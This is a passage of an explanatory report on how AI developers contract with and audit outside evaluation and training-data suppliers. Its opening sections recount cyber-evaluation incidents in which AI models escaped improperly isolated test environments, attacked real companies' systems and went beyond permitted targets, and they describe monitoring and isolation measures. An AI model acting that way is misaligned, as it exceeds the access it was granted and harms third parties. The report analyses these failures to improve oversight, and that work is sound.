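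Google had known for about seven weeks by then. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, it confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, and had seen no need to announce them because no damage had occurred. It did inform the three companies and federal authorities.

Anthropic's first search had missed the January run. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, staff found a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments, and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This much wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

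### What a 1 per cent audit would have found

Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, automatically and after the fact. It hasn't disclosed how large the samples were or whether it drew them at random.

If Anthropic had drawn 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs at random, or about 1,410, it would have had about a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of drawing at least one of the six harmful runs, and about a four-in-a-million chance of drawing runs from all three incidents. For an even chance of drawing at least one harmful run, it would have had to examine 11 per cent of the runs, or about 15,400. The reviewer would then have had to notice the intrusion in the record of a run that lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

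The same sample would have worked far better if the auditors had looked for the open connection instead of the break-in. The last three rows of this table use invented shares because nobody has published how many runs had live internet access.

| What the auditor looks for | Runs affected | Average number in a 1% sample | Chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a real system | 6 | 0.06 | 6% |
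| Open connection, if 0.1% of runs had one | 141 | 1.4 | 76% |
| Open connection, if 1% of runs had one | 1,410 | 14 | over 99.9% |
| Open connection, if 10% of runs had one | 14,101 | 141 | over 99.9% |

It would take less work to test the network settings before the runs begin. Runs of the same scenario usually share these settings, so a short program can test them by trying to load a public web page from inside the environment. If the page loads, the environment isn't isolated. One test per scenario would take almost no effort and would probably have exposed the fault. Irregular often changes the parameters between experiments, so it would have to repeat the test after each change.

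A check of the settings can't find a flaw that nobody knows about, like the one that let OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face. Monitoring network traffic during the test can catch some of what such a check misses. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute ran a separate evaluation with internet access deliberately enabled, and models went beyond their permitted targets. OpenAI says the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and that staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection. By contrast, Irregular's open connection seems to have gone unnoticed for months.

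A refund based on harmful runs would have been too small to deter a supplier. Suppose a developer had paid $1 million for all 141,006 runs. If only the six harmful runs counted as defective, an extrapolated refund would average about $43. If 10 per cent of runs had an open connection and all of those counted, it would average $100,000. A contract therefore has to treat the open connection as the defect, whether or not a model used it.

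### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a postmortem dated 14 August, concentrates on one scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked that no real company used it, but they missed a little-known website with the same name. The environment had internet access, and in a handful of runs models attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular says the incidents were hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

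Irregular says that all the public disclosures concern "the same underlying issue" and that the issue originated in a single scenario. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each happened in a different fictional scenario. Only one of the three involved a real company with the same name as the target. Perhaps Irregular means that one mistake in its network controls affected several scenarios, which would fit both accounts. The difference would matter in a contract, because a duty to report faults in "the affected scenario" would have covered only one of Anthropic's three incidents.

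*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected, saying that its investigation was still going on. A week later Irregular explained that it had timed the postmortem to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", though elsewhere in the same text it mentioned only "some of the relevant parties". Google's incidents remained secret for another five weeks. Irregular has since said that it notified all relevant developers in late July. If so, it informed its customers but not the public, possibly because its contracts required confidentiality.

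It is also unclear whether the open connection breached the agreed specification. Anthropic attributes the connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and said the evaluations typically had internet access. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes necessary because real attackers use the internet. If the written terms didn't state which tests had to be offline, Irregular could answer any claim by saying it had delivered what the developer ordered.

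The models' behaviour would complicate a claim further. Anthropic at first considered the incidents more an operational failure than a model failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. A supplier could argue that a better-behaved model would have stopped at the first sign of a real company, so the developer should bear part of the loss.

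Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure at a conference in London on 3 November, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the company had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, since the earliest known incident dates from January. The time pressure was real, as Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation with thousands of simulations. If its customers set those deadlines, a penalty would give Irregular a reason to check more carefully but no extra time to do so. A contract could add a day for checks before the runs begin, though the developer would have to accept the delay.

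Other security specialists were harsher. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Maundrill that the same problem appearing at several developers was either a stunt or a sign that "they weren't paying enough attention during testing". There is no evidence of a stunt, but Anthropic has admitted that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Martin noted that Irregular denied any "sophisticated cyber action", while Anthropic had described one of its models going to "extensive lengths" to carry out an attack. Bloomberg reported in November that Lahav had still disclosed few technical details, despite publishing an 11,000-word essay in August on the future of AI security. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the fixes would prevent a similar mistake in another scenario.

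### Consequences for Irregular and its customers

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted its own, but paused outside testing of unreleased models for longer, resuming it by 31 August. The pause applied to external cyber evaluations generally, so testing firms not involved in the incidents may also have lost work. Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

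Before it restarted outside testing, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. They apply in full to partners that run cyber evaluations on their own systems. Such a partner should:

- run the tests in a hardened environment that connects only to the model, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model look for ways out of the environment first, under close human supervision;
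- confirm that the task is solvable, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere;
- state in every prompt what the model may and may not touch, in the form of an instruction such as "You should not access the internet";
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if the model leaves the permitted area.

For tests that need the internet, Anthropic and the partner will work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that strays. Most of these practices concern the shared environment, where the fault lay. A buyer of training tasks would want at least the check that a task is solvable. The published list includes no refund or penalty for a partner that ignores it, although Anthropic can presumably withhold access to its models. It also doesn't require a partner to report a fault found in another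 customer's test. OpenAI has promised to review how it sets expectations for isolation and monitoring with outside testers, and to set up clearer processes for reporting incidents.

No customer is publicly known to have dropped Irregular. OpenAI said in August that it would continue the partnership, Anthropic said it looked forward to "our joint work on security", and Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, not including Irregular (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). But those agreements mostly concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring works, so they don't suggest that Irregular lost a contract for testing models' hacking skills.

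By December 2026, neither Irregular nor its customers had announced a refund, a penalty or compensation for the organisations whose systems the models entered. If the contracts provided for penalties, the parties could have settled them privately. The fees developers pay Irregular are not public either.

The known lawsuits are against the developer OpenAI, not Irregular, and concern the Hugging Face attack. California sued on 16 November, alleging consumer protection violations and a public nuisance, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state's attorney general called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and it is unclear whether the 80 include the one at Irregular. A group called LASST has also sued under the state's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system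 breach incident*. When Martin asked in August whether any affected organisation was considering legal action, Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not respond.

If courts hold developers liable for what their models do during tests, developers will have a stronger reason to make suppliers share the cost. OpenAI's published security rules already do this to a limited extent, but it is not publicly known whether Irregular's agreement includes them.

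### Records, notice and past runs

A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposed in October 2026 that contracts for AI testing should cover the supplier's infrastructure as well as the individual test. The supplier would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, the network access in effect, the permitted targets, the model's safeguards and whether other customers shared the system. It would have to notify a customer of any material fault in a configuration or service that the customer's runs had used, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. The customer could also ask the supplier to identify which of the customer's past runs had used the faulty configuration.

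In July, Anthropic had to guess which transcripts might have involved internet access, and it guessed wrong about the set that contained the January incident. With reliable run records of network access, staff could have listed the exposed runs within hours and read those first. The records would have to contain a measurement of actual access, because both companies believed that the tests were offline, and a log that copied the intended setting would have listed the faulty runs as isolated. SC Media seems to recognise this in its phrase "effective network-access policy". The result of the web-page test would be suitable evidence.

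The duty to notify would have changed less. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, apparently without needing a contract clause. The long delay was between January and July, when neither side knew about the open connection, so Irregular had nothing to report. A clause would still help a small customer, whose goodwill matters less to the supplier than OpenAI's. It would not have made Google's incidents public any sooner, because only customers would have a right to be notified.

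Mapping might have revealed the January incident a few weeks earlier, if Irregular still had the logs. Irregular reviewed what it called all relevant logs after Anthropic's warning, yet it was Anthropic that found the January run, in August. Either the review didn't extend that far back, or it missed the run, or Irregular lacked the records to connect the run with the fault. SC Media warns about this last possibility, since logs expire and configurations change without a lasting record of which jobs used them. Even a perfect map shows only which runs were exposed, so someone still has to read them to find out whether a model did any harm.

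SC Media's proposal sets no penalty for breaching these duties, and a badly chosen penalty could backfire. A supplier that had to notify four customers of every fault, and pay each of them, might prefer not to look for faults. A contract could reduce this problem by charging much less for faults the supplier reports than for faults a customer discovers. A missing run record could carry a small fixed charge, like a missing record of a blind solve.

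When several developers share a supplier, a discovery by one can protect the others. Suppose four developers each have six harmful runs and each audits 1 per cent of its runs. Each has about a 6 per cent chance of drawing a harmful run, but the chance that at least one of the four does so is about 21 per cent. With a duty to notify, all four would benefit from that higher chance of detection. They would also be tempted to leave the auditing to one another, so each contract should specify who tests the shared configuration and how often.

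The same clauses would suit training environments that a supplier sells to several developers, which are probably common because exclusive rights are expensive. The developer runs the training itself, so the two sides would have to divide the record-keeping. The supplier would record which version of each environment and grader it delivered to each customer, and the developer would record which training runs used them. If one customer found a loophole in a grader, the supplier could warn the others within days, and they could look up the affected runs.

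However, the supplier can pass on only what it is told, and developers often don't tell suppliers how they use an environment. A developer that finds a loophole may prefer to fix its own copy quietly and let competitors train on the faulty one. The contract would therefore also have to require customers to report loopholes to the supplier, perhaps in return for a credit on the next order.

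## Reputation and repeat business among training-data suppliers

A developer that receives careless work can stop ordering from the supplier. This requires no penalty clause or lawsuit, and it works even if the supplier couldn't pay a penalty. But losing later orders punishes the supplier only if it expected to profit from them and can't easily replace them.

### Why honesty requires a price above cost

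Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing future business is enough to keep a seller honest. Their model has no courts to enforce promises about quality. Buyers can't judge quality before they buy, but if a seller cheats one of them, they all find out and never trust it again. Even then, a seller will always cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good work, because it has no future profits to lose. To keep the seller honest, the price must exceed cost by enough that the seller's future profits are worth more than the gain from cheating once.

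Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large that margin must be. An earlier version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives a short derivation. Let *p* be the price, *c* the cost of good work, *c₀* the cost of the worst work a seller can get away with, and *r* the interest rate from one order to the next. A cheat earns p − c₀ once and leaves the market. An honest seller earns p − c on this order and every later one, which is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today. Honesty pays at least as well if

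p ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

The margin needed to deter cheating is therefore one period's interest on the money saved by cheating. In the 1,000-task contract, careful work costs $600 a task and careless work $300, so cheating saves $300. A start-up that borrows at 20 per cent a year pays about 4.7 per cent a quarter, so a margin of $14 a task would be enough. The contract's price of $1,000 a task includes a margin of $400.

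The formula assumes that orders continue forever and that buyers always notice bad work by the next order. Shapiro found that if buyers notice only some of the time, the margin has to be divided by the probability that they notice. The margin rises to $17 if that probability is 82 per cent, and to about $206 if it is 6.8 per cent. A long delay before buyers notice also raises the margin.

Developers that make suppliers compete on price therefore weaken their threat to drop careless ones. At $650 a task, a careful supplier would earn $50,000 a quarter, or $200,000 over the next year. An 82 per cent chance of losing that is an expected loss of $164,000, less than the $300,000 the supplier could save on one careless delivery.

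### Four more quarters of orders

Suppose the supplier charges the full price of $1,000 a task and expects four more orders of the same size. If it stays careful, it will earn $400 on each of 4,000 tasks, or $1.6 million. If the buyer leaves after a failed audit, careless work costs the supplier an average of 82 per cent of that, more than four times what it saves. Tampering with five tasks, which the audit catches 6.8 per cent of the time, costs it an average of $109,000, barely more than the $100,000 bribe in the earlier example. The table shows the results when future orders are worth less to the supplier.

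| What the supplier expects | Future profit at stake | Average loss from careless work (gain: $300,000) | Average loss from tampering (gain: $100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four more orders | $1.6 million | $1.3 million | $109,000 |
| The same, discounted at 20% a year | $1.43 million | $1.2 million | $97,000 |
| Four more orders, but a 20% chance each quarter that the account ends anyway | $945,000 | $775,000 | $64,000 |
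| Four more orders, or another customer who would bring in $300 profit a task | $400,000 | $328,000 | $27,000 |

The threat of losing the account is just enough to prevent widespread carelessness even in the last row. It prevents tampering only in the first row, and only if reviewers can tell a planted defect from an honest mistake. If any defect in the sample ended the account, a careful supplier would lose the account in 35 per cent of audits anyway, and tampering would add only about $72,000 to its average loss. The careful supplier would also expect to be dropped before long, so it would have less reason to stay careful.

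When a supplier knows that an order is its last from a buyer, the prospect of repeat business no longer discourages it from delivering poor work. A developer that plans to change suppliers therefore needs the right to a refund or to withhold part of the payment for the final delivery, or it should keep its plans private until the delivery arrives.

### Scale AI's lost customers in 2025

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49 per cent stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Days later OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*. Google also planned to leave. It was Scale's largest customer, according to a Reuters report cited by Buteau in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*.

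Google's reported reason was a conflict of interest. Scale's customers tell it what they want their models to learn, and rivals feared that Meta would now find out. OpenAI's spokesperson instead told Metz that over the previous six to 12 months the company had found that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide, and that it had begun winding down the work before Meta's deal. But just after the deal, OpenAI's chief financial officer had indicated that the company would keep working with Scale. The deal may have sped up a decision that OpenAI was already moving towards.

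The most direct complaint about quality came from inside Meta, the customer with the least reason to worry about the conflict. *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* (Zeff and Temkin, 2025) cites several anonymous sources who said that researchers in Meta's most advanced AI group thought Scale's data was poor and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. Meta denied that there were quality problems.

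A supplier can do everything its contract requires and still lose the account because the customer's needs have changed. Scale may have lost work for this reason rather than through carelessness. It had built its business on a large, low-paid workforce that did simple labelling, and developers increasingly wanted material from doctors, lawyers and scientists.

The departures hurt Scale, which laid off 200 people in its data-labelling business in July 2025. Its new chief executive partly blamed "shifts in market demand". Large developers can leave quickly, and a supplier has reason to fear it. But if they often leave because of an investment or a change in training methods, good work does less to protect an account, so suppliers have less reason to put effort into it. The third row of the table shows this effect. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*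 that data-labelling customers have also cut their spending from time to time.

### The Mercor breach of 2026

Mercor, one of the firms that gained from Scale's troubles, had its own crisis nine months later. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that many companies use. Mercor confirmed that the attack had led to a breach that may have exposed company and user data, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

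The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, including contractors' personal details, video interviews and source code. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the stolen data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day (more than $1.5 million). It is unclear how much training material the hackers obtained.

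Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, while two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta was reportedly worried that the hackers had learned how it develops its models. Its suspension was still in force in July, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary of news reports.

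Mercor kept growing anyway. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to the same summary, an average of about $102 million a month. By June it was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year, or $167 million a month, so sales must have risen in the months after the breach. Nieva (2026) reported in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* that Mercor was seeking $500 million in July at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation of the previous October. Meta's share of Mercor's sales is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what the suspension cost.

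The breach is an imperfect test of reputation, because it began in someone else's software and had nothing to do with the quality of Mercor's tasks. Customers may reasonably have forgiven it more readily than they would forgive a supplier for faking its records of blind solves. Still, every customer knew about the breach, as Klein and Leffler's model requires, and only Meta is reported to have stopped buying. Irregular's customers also mostly stayed after its faulty test environment became public. A weak grader attracts far less attention than either incident, and often only one developer will know about it.

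### Whether a bad record follows a supplier

Even within one developer, researchers may not learn of each other's problems with a supplier. The Information reports that at some companies individual teams or researchers sign their own contracts with data suppliers, while at others, such as OpenAI, a central data team manages the relationships. Where teams sign their own contracts, a researcher who rejects a supplier's spreadsheets may never hear that a colleague is about to order legal tasks from the same supplier.

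Suppose a supplier has the example contract with four teams at the same developer. If only the team it cheats stops buying, it risks $1.6 million. If the teams share a record and all four would leave, it risks $6.4 million under the same contracts, and the average loss from tampering with five tasks rises from $109,000 to $435,000. The supplier might respond by tampering with all four deliveries for a total of $400,000 in bribes, but it would then have about a 25 per cent chance of being caught by at least one audit, and its average loss would be almost $1.6 million.

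Such a record would take little work to keep. Each entry could list the supplier, the people behind it, the number of tasks audited, the number that failed and the evidence for each failure. Because the record would stay inside one company, it would avoid most of the legal problems of sharing ratings with competitors. But researchers would have to check it before ordering, and those who buy for themselves to save time might not.

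Word about a supplier spreads less easily between developers. Scale's terms treat its agreements and order forms as confidential, and other suppliers may have similar clauses. A developer that warned its rivals about faulty biology tasks would also reveal that it was training a model in biology. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models a market where buyers can't judge quality perfectly even after use. Good firms in that market gain customers because fewer of their existing ones leave dissatisfied and because word of mouth brings in new ones. If developers keep their experiences secret, good suppliers lose much of the benefit of word of mouth.

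Disgraced suppliers can also start again under a new name. Klein and Leffler assume that a firm can't do this within the same industry, but the founders of a small environment company could probably do it within weeks. In Shapiro's model, buyers pay newcomers only the price of the worst work until they have proved themselves, so a supplier that abandons a good name loses money. Without that rule, newcomers could sell bad work at a good price for one period and disappear.

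Newcomers to this trade probably do not face such a discount. The Information reports that contracts range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and that start-ups can reach $10 million in annualised revenue fairly quickly. In the example, a new firm that received the full price for 1,000 carelessly made tasks would make a profit of $700,000 on its first order, and its founders could then do the same under another name. A buyer could prevent most of the damage by ordering only 100 tasks at first and auditing 20 of them. The audit would cost $12,000, and the smaller order would limit the profit from careless work to $70,000. The buyer should also ask who the founders are and whom they have supplied before.

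Some founders may not plan to stay in the business long. The blogger andersonbcdefg argues that environments lose nearly all their value once models have learned the skill they teach, and that newcomers with AI coding tools will crowd the market. On this view, a lone researcher might make a quick million from environments but should not expect to build a lasting company. This is one person's opinion, but a founder who follows it will have little interest in repeat orders.

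### Resale and sales to Chinese laboratories

A supplier that loses one developer can look for other buyers, including some in China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, found at least nine American companies that sell training data to Chinese AI laboratories, and estimates the trade at about half a billion dollars. Forbes had earlier reported a similar figure, $500 million a year, for the six largest laboratories. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got its figure from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk's figure may come from the same source.

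Suppliers depend on Chinese customers to very different degrees. AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its $100 million annualised revenue from them. Mercor got about 2 per cent of its revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026, and in December its chief executive put the share below 1 per cent, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian account of a quarrel between Mercor and its competitors. The share could grow, since The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia and is seeking Chinese developers as clients.

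An American developer that dropped AfterQuery would put at risk at most the other half of AfterQuery's revenue. In the example contract, if another customer would bring in $300 of profit a task, losing the account would cost the supplier only $100 a task. If the new customer paid as well as the old one, the supplier would lose nothing by being dropped, so the threat would disappear.

A supplier that can resell its tasks can more easily replace a lost customer. Once it has made a set of tasks, selling it again costs almost nothing. Micro1, one of Mercor's competitors, earns a gross margin of 80 to 90 per cent on data it can sell to several customers, according to Inc. Russia, compared with about 33 per cent across Mercor's whole business. ChinaTalk argues that because environments lose value as models improve, suppliers want to sell each one to as many customers as possible while it is still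 useful. A supplier whose tasks one developer has rejected could offer them to another that hasn't heard about the problem.

Exclusive contracts cost four or five times as much, but they prevent a supplier from selling the same environment to other developers. They also give the supplier more to lose. Klein and Leffler point out that an investment a firm can't recover elsewhere works like a deposit, because the firm forfeits it if its customers leave. A supplier that pays for an elaborate copy of an office program, and can use it only for one developer's tasks, loses that investment if the developer leaves. If the supplier is allowed to resell the copy, it can recover much of the money.

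However, the Chinese market also gives suppliers a reason to keep leading American developers satisfied. Chinese laboratories reportedly buy the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work, and Surge advertises on its website that its environments come from "the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". If Chinese buyers learned that Anthropic had rejected a supplier's tasks, the supplier could lose sales in both countries, though these buyers are currently unlikely to find out.

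American politics may reduce suppliers' sales to Chinese companies. In August 2026 Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said that suppliers wanting American government contracts should not also help Chinese companies on a Pentagon list develop AI, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). A supplier that gave up its Chinese customers would depend more on its remaining ones and have more reason to fear losing them.

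### When a few customers can ruin a supplier

For many suppliers, losing a single account would be disastrous whatever happens in China. Most environment start-ups have at most three customers, so a single developer may provide a third or more of a start-up's revenue. Even Mercor got about 91 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from companies that build AI models, and its investors worry that one of these customers might change its purchasing plans.

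Developers can also switch suppliers quickly because they usually buy from several at once. Meta, for example, was already working with Surge and Mercor before it invested in Scale. A developer can move next month's order to another existing supplier without negotiating a new relationship, which makes its threat to switch believable.

A developer's threat to drop a supplier is less believable when the supplier is large. A developer that buys 50,000 tasks a month from one firm probably can't replace them in a few weeks, and trying to would disrupt its training schedule. It could more realistically cut its next order by a fifth and give that share to whichever supplier did best in recent audits.

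### Preferred-supplier lists and shared ratings

A *preferred-supplier list* makes this kind of response routine. Suppliers that pass several audits get larger orders and faster payment, and those that fail lose these advantages for a fixed period. In the example, a one-quarter suspension would cost a careless supplier $328,000 on average, only just more than it saved, and a two-quarter suspension would cost about $656,000. Unlike permanent exclusion, suspension also leaves the supplier a reason to do its remaining work properly, because it can return.

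The list could also require every task to pass the cheap automatic checks before a supplier gets paid. In Shapiro's model, a higher minimum standard reduces what a seller can save by cheating, so a smaller profit margin is enough to keep it honest. If the checks forced careless suppliers to spend at least $450 a task instead of $300, the saving would fall by half, and so would the necessary margin. The drawback is that a minimum standard removes cheap goods some buyers would have been happy with, such as rough tasks that a developer might want for an early experiment.

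Developers could also share supplier ratings with each other, so that a supplier that cheated one of them would risk losing them all. However, a handful of companies buy most training environments, and competitors that agree not to deal with a supplier may violate antitrust law. If developers also exchanged prices, they could use the ratings as cover for paying suppliers less. The safest arrangement is probably for an independent body to collect audit results without prices, and for each developer to decide alone what to buy.

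A false rating could also lead to a defamation claim. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld an award of $350,000 against a credit-reporting agency that had wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. Truth is generally a defence, so a rating should contain facts that the supplier can check, such as that a particular version of a grader gave full marks to a wrong answer. A general label such as "unreliable supplier" is much harder to defend. The supplier should see each entry before other developers do and have a chance to reply.

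Developers would also have reasons to misuse the ratings. A developer with an excellent small supplier might say nothing, since praise would lead rival developers to buy from a firm that can produce only so many tasks. It might also exaggerate the faults of a firm that mainly served a rival. Random audits reduce both problems if developers report every result. Full reporting also protects large suppliers, because a firm that sells 50,000 tasks a month will attract more complaints than one that sells 500, even if its work is better. The ratings should therefore give the share of audited tasks that failed, and old results should eventually expire so that a supplier that has improved can win back customers.

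## Falsified certificates, planted backdoors and suppliers who cannot pay

Refunds, penalties and lost orders help only if somebody notices the bad work. Sapa Profiles, an aluminium manufacturer in Portland, Oregon, falsified strength tests for about 19 years before investigators stopped it. NASA blames the company's metal for two failed satellite launches that cost more than $700 million. The company paid about $46.9 million to settle the case, less than 7 per cent of that loss. A buyer of training environments could face similar problems, since a supplier's records may be false and the supplier may do far more damage than it will ever pay for.

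### Altered strength tests at Sapa Profiles

Sapa Profiles made extrusions, long pieces of aluminium that a press forces through a shaped opening. To test a batch, a laboratory stretched a small sample until it broke and recorded the force at which the metal deformed permanently, the greatest stress it withstood and how far it lengthened. If the sample failed the test, the company had to retest the batch or scrap it, which cost money and delayed the order.

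Employees at two sites avoided this by changing the results, according to facts the company's parent admitted in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019).

| | Smaller plant, 1996–2006 | Main laboratory, 2002–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | The plant manager, whom the agreement does not name | Dennis Balius, the laboratory supervisor |
| Method | Changing figures by hand on paper forms | Changing figures in the company's software |
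| Results altered | About 2,019 | At least 4,126 |
| Customers affected | More than 200 | About 251 |
| Profit on the orders | $420,000 | $1.42 million |
| Leader's bonuses during the scheme | $170,130 | $51,412 |

The bonuses depended partly on how much the plant produced, so a failed test could cost the person responsible for it some of his pay.

An order from spring 2002 shows how the pressure built up. Two contractors had ordered about 45 extrusions for joints that break apart on command, some of them for missiles. The first two batches failed their tests, and the company told one customer about the second failure. It then sent four samples of a third batch to an outside laboratory, and all four failed. The plant then changed a failing 5 to a passing 8, covered another result with correction fluid and shipped the metal.

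### Why checking certificates missed the fraud

Customers received the metal with a certificate stating that it had passed. An auditor who compared the certificate with the specification would have found no discrepancy, because the employees had altered the figures to match. Independent laboratory testing did not help either, because the laboratory sent its results to the plant, which typed the certificate. A buyer who pays for an outside review of training tasks should therefore receive the findings directly from the reviewer.

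Visits to the laboratory were also a poor check. Balius had technicians run the testing machines faster than the standards allowed and slow them down before customers or auditors arrived. They also did only one retest after a failure when the rules required two. The written instructions for altering results had begun as a guide to correcting typing errors, so they could have looked legitimate.

Testing the metal itself would have been harder to defeat. Customers could have retested a random sample, without having to retest "every single component", which NASA's director for launch services said the agency was "not able" to do. The main laboratory's 4,126 altered results come to about 16 for each affected customer, or slightly more than one a year. Suppose a customer bought 50 batches a year, one of them with a false certificate, and retested ten at random. It would have a 20 per cent chance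 of retesting the false one in any year and a 67 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five years. Ten such customers sharing their results would have an 89 per cent chance of retesting at least one false batch in the first year. The chance of detection would be somewhat lower, because the metal was uneven and a bad batch might pass a second test by luck.

Training tasks are easier to check than metal in one respect, because a strength test destroys the sample, whereas a buyer can run a grader as often as it likes on the same copy it will use in training. A supplier's report that an expert solved every task blind is, like Sapa's certificates, the supplier's own claim. The buyer's equivalent of testing the metal is to have another expert solve 20 of the tasks.

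### How the fraud came to light

Several employees had tried to stop the alterations. One at the smaller plant showed the altered forms to Balius, who was already altering results himself. The employee later told the quality-assurance manager, who replied that new software would soon make handwritten changes impossible. In July 2014 a laboratory technician wrote to the main plant's manager that they had been told to "fake tests" and expected to lose their job for saying so. The plant manager asked the quality-assurance manager to speak to the technician, and the alterations continued.

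The outside investigation had begun by then. NASA's inspector general subpoenaed the company's records in April 2013, and the company sent black-and-white scans. In 2014 the investigators asked for the original forms, and the company's own lawyers noticed that some of the changes were in ink of a different colour. The manager of the smaller plant, who had made them, was colour-blind. When the lawyers interviewed Balius, he didn't mention the changes in the software, which continued until the summer of 2015, more than two years after the subpoena.

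NASA has less direct evidence that the metal caused two failed launches. In 2009 and again in 2011, the nose cone of a Taurus XL rocket failed to open and the satellite inside never reached orbit. Orbital Sciences made the rockets, and SpaceNews identified its NASA contract in the court documents. NASA tested extrusions from a March 2007 order that had come with a passing certificate, and they failed. Nobody could recover the original computer data, so it is unclear whether anyone had altered that result. Sapa Profiles disputes that its metal caused the launch failures, and no court has decided the question.

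There was also no wreckage to examine. NASA's *Overview of the Glory Mishap Investigation Results for Public Release* says the first inquiry into the 2011 launch found that a joint along one side of the nose cone had not broken fully. Investigators suspected that a rubber part had shifted during flight, but couldn't establish a root cause. After the 2009 failure, engineers had replaced the gas system that pushes the nose cone open, but the second satellite was still lost. An AI developer might similarly spend months adjusting its training settings if a supplier's records gave no reason to suspect the tasks.

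### What the company and its employees paid

The Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* reports that the company agreed to pay $34.1 million in restitution, give up $1.8 million in profits and pay another $11 million to settle civil claims. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud on 13 May 2019 and received three years' probation, according to the department's *United States v. Hydro Extrusion Portland, INC., f/k/a Sapa Profiles, Inc* (2019). Balius went to prison for three years.

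The $46.9 million is about 26 times the company's profit on the orders with altered results. Under Becker's condition, a penalty that large should deter a company that expects investigators to catch it even 4 per cent of the time. But nobody in 1996 could have known how large the penalty would be 23 years later. The people who altered the results earned the bonuses, while the company paid nearly all of the money. An environment supplier that pays its contractors by the task creates a similar conflict.

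### Suppliers with too little to lose

A company is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why this weakens deterrence even when courts work perfectly. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all he can lose. If a supplier can lose at most *W*, audits catch its misconduct with probability *q* and it gains *g*, the threat fails whenever

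qW < g.

Raising the penalty above W, the most the supplier can pay, has no further effect. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate this inability to pay from the problem of the "disappearing defendant", who never comes to court. The distinction matters because a penalty multiplier can make up for offenders who escape detection, but it can't make a firm pay more than it has.

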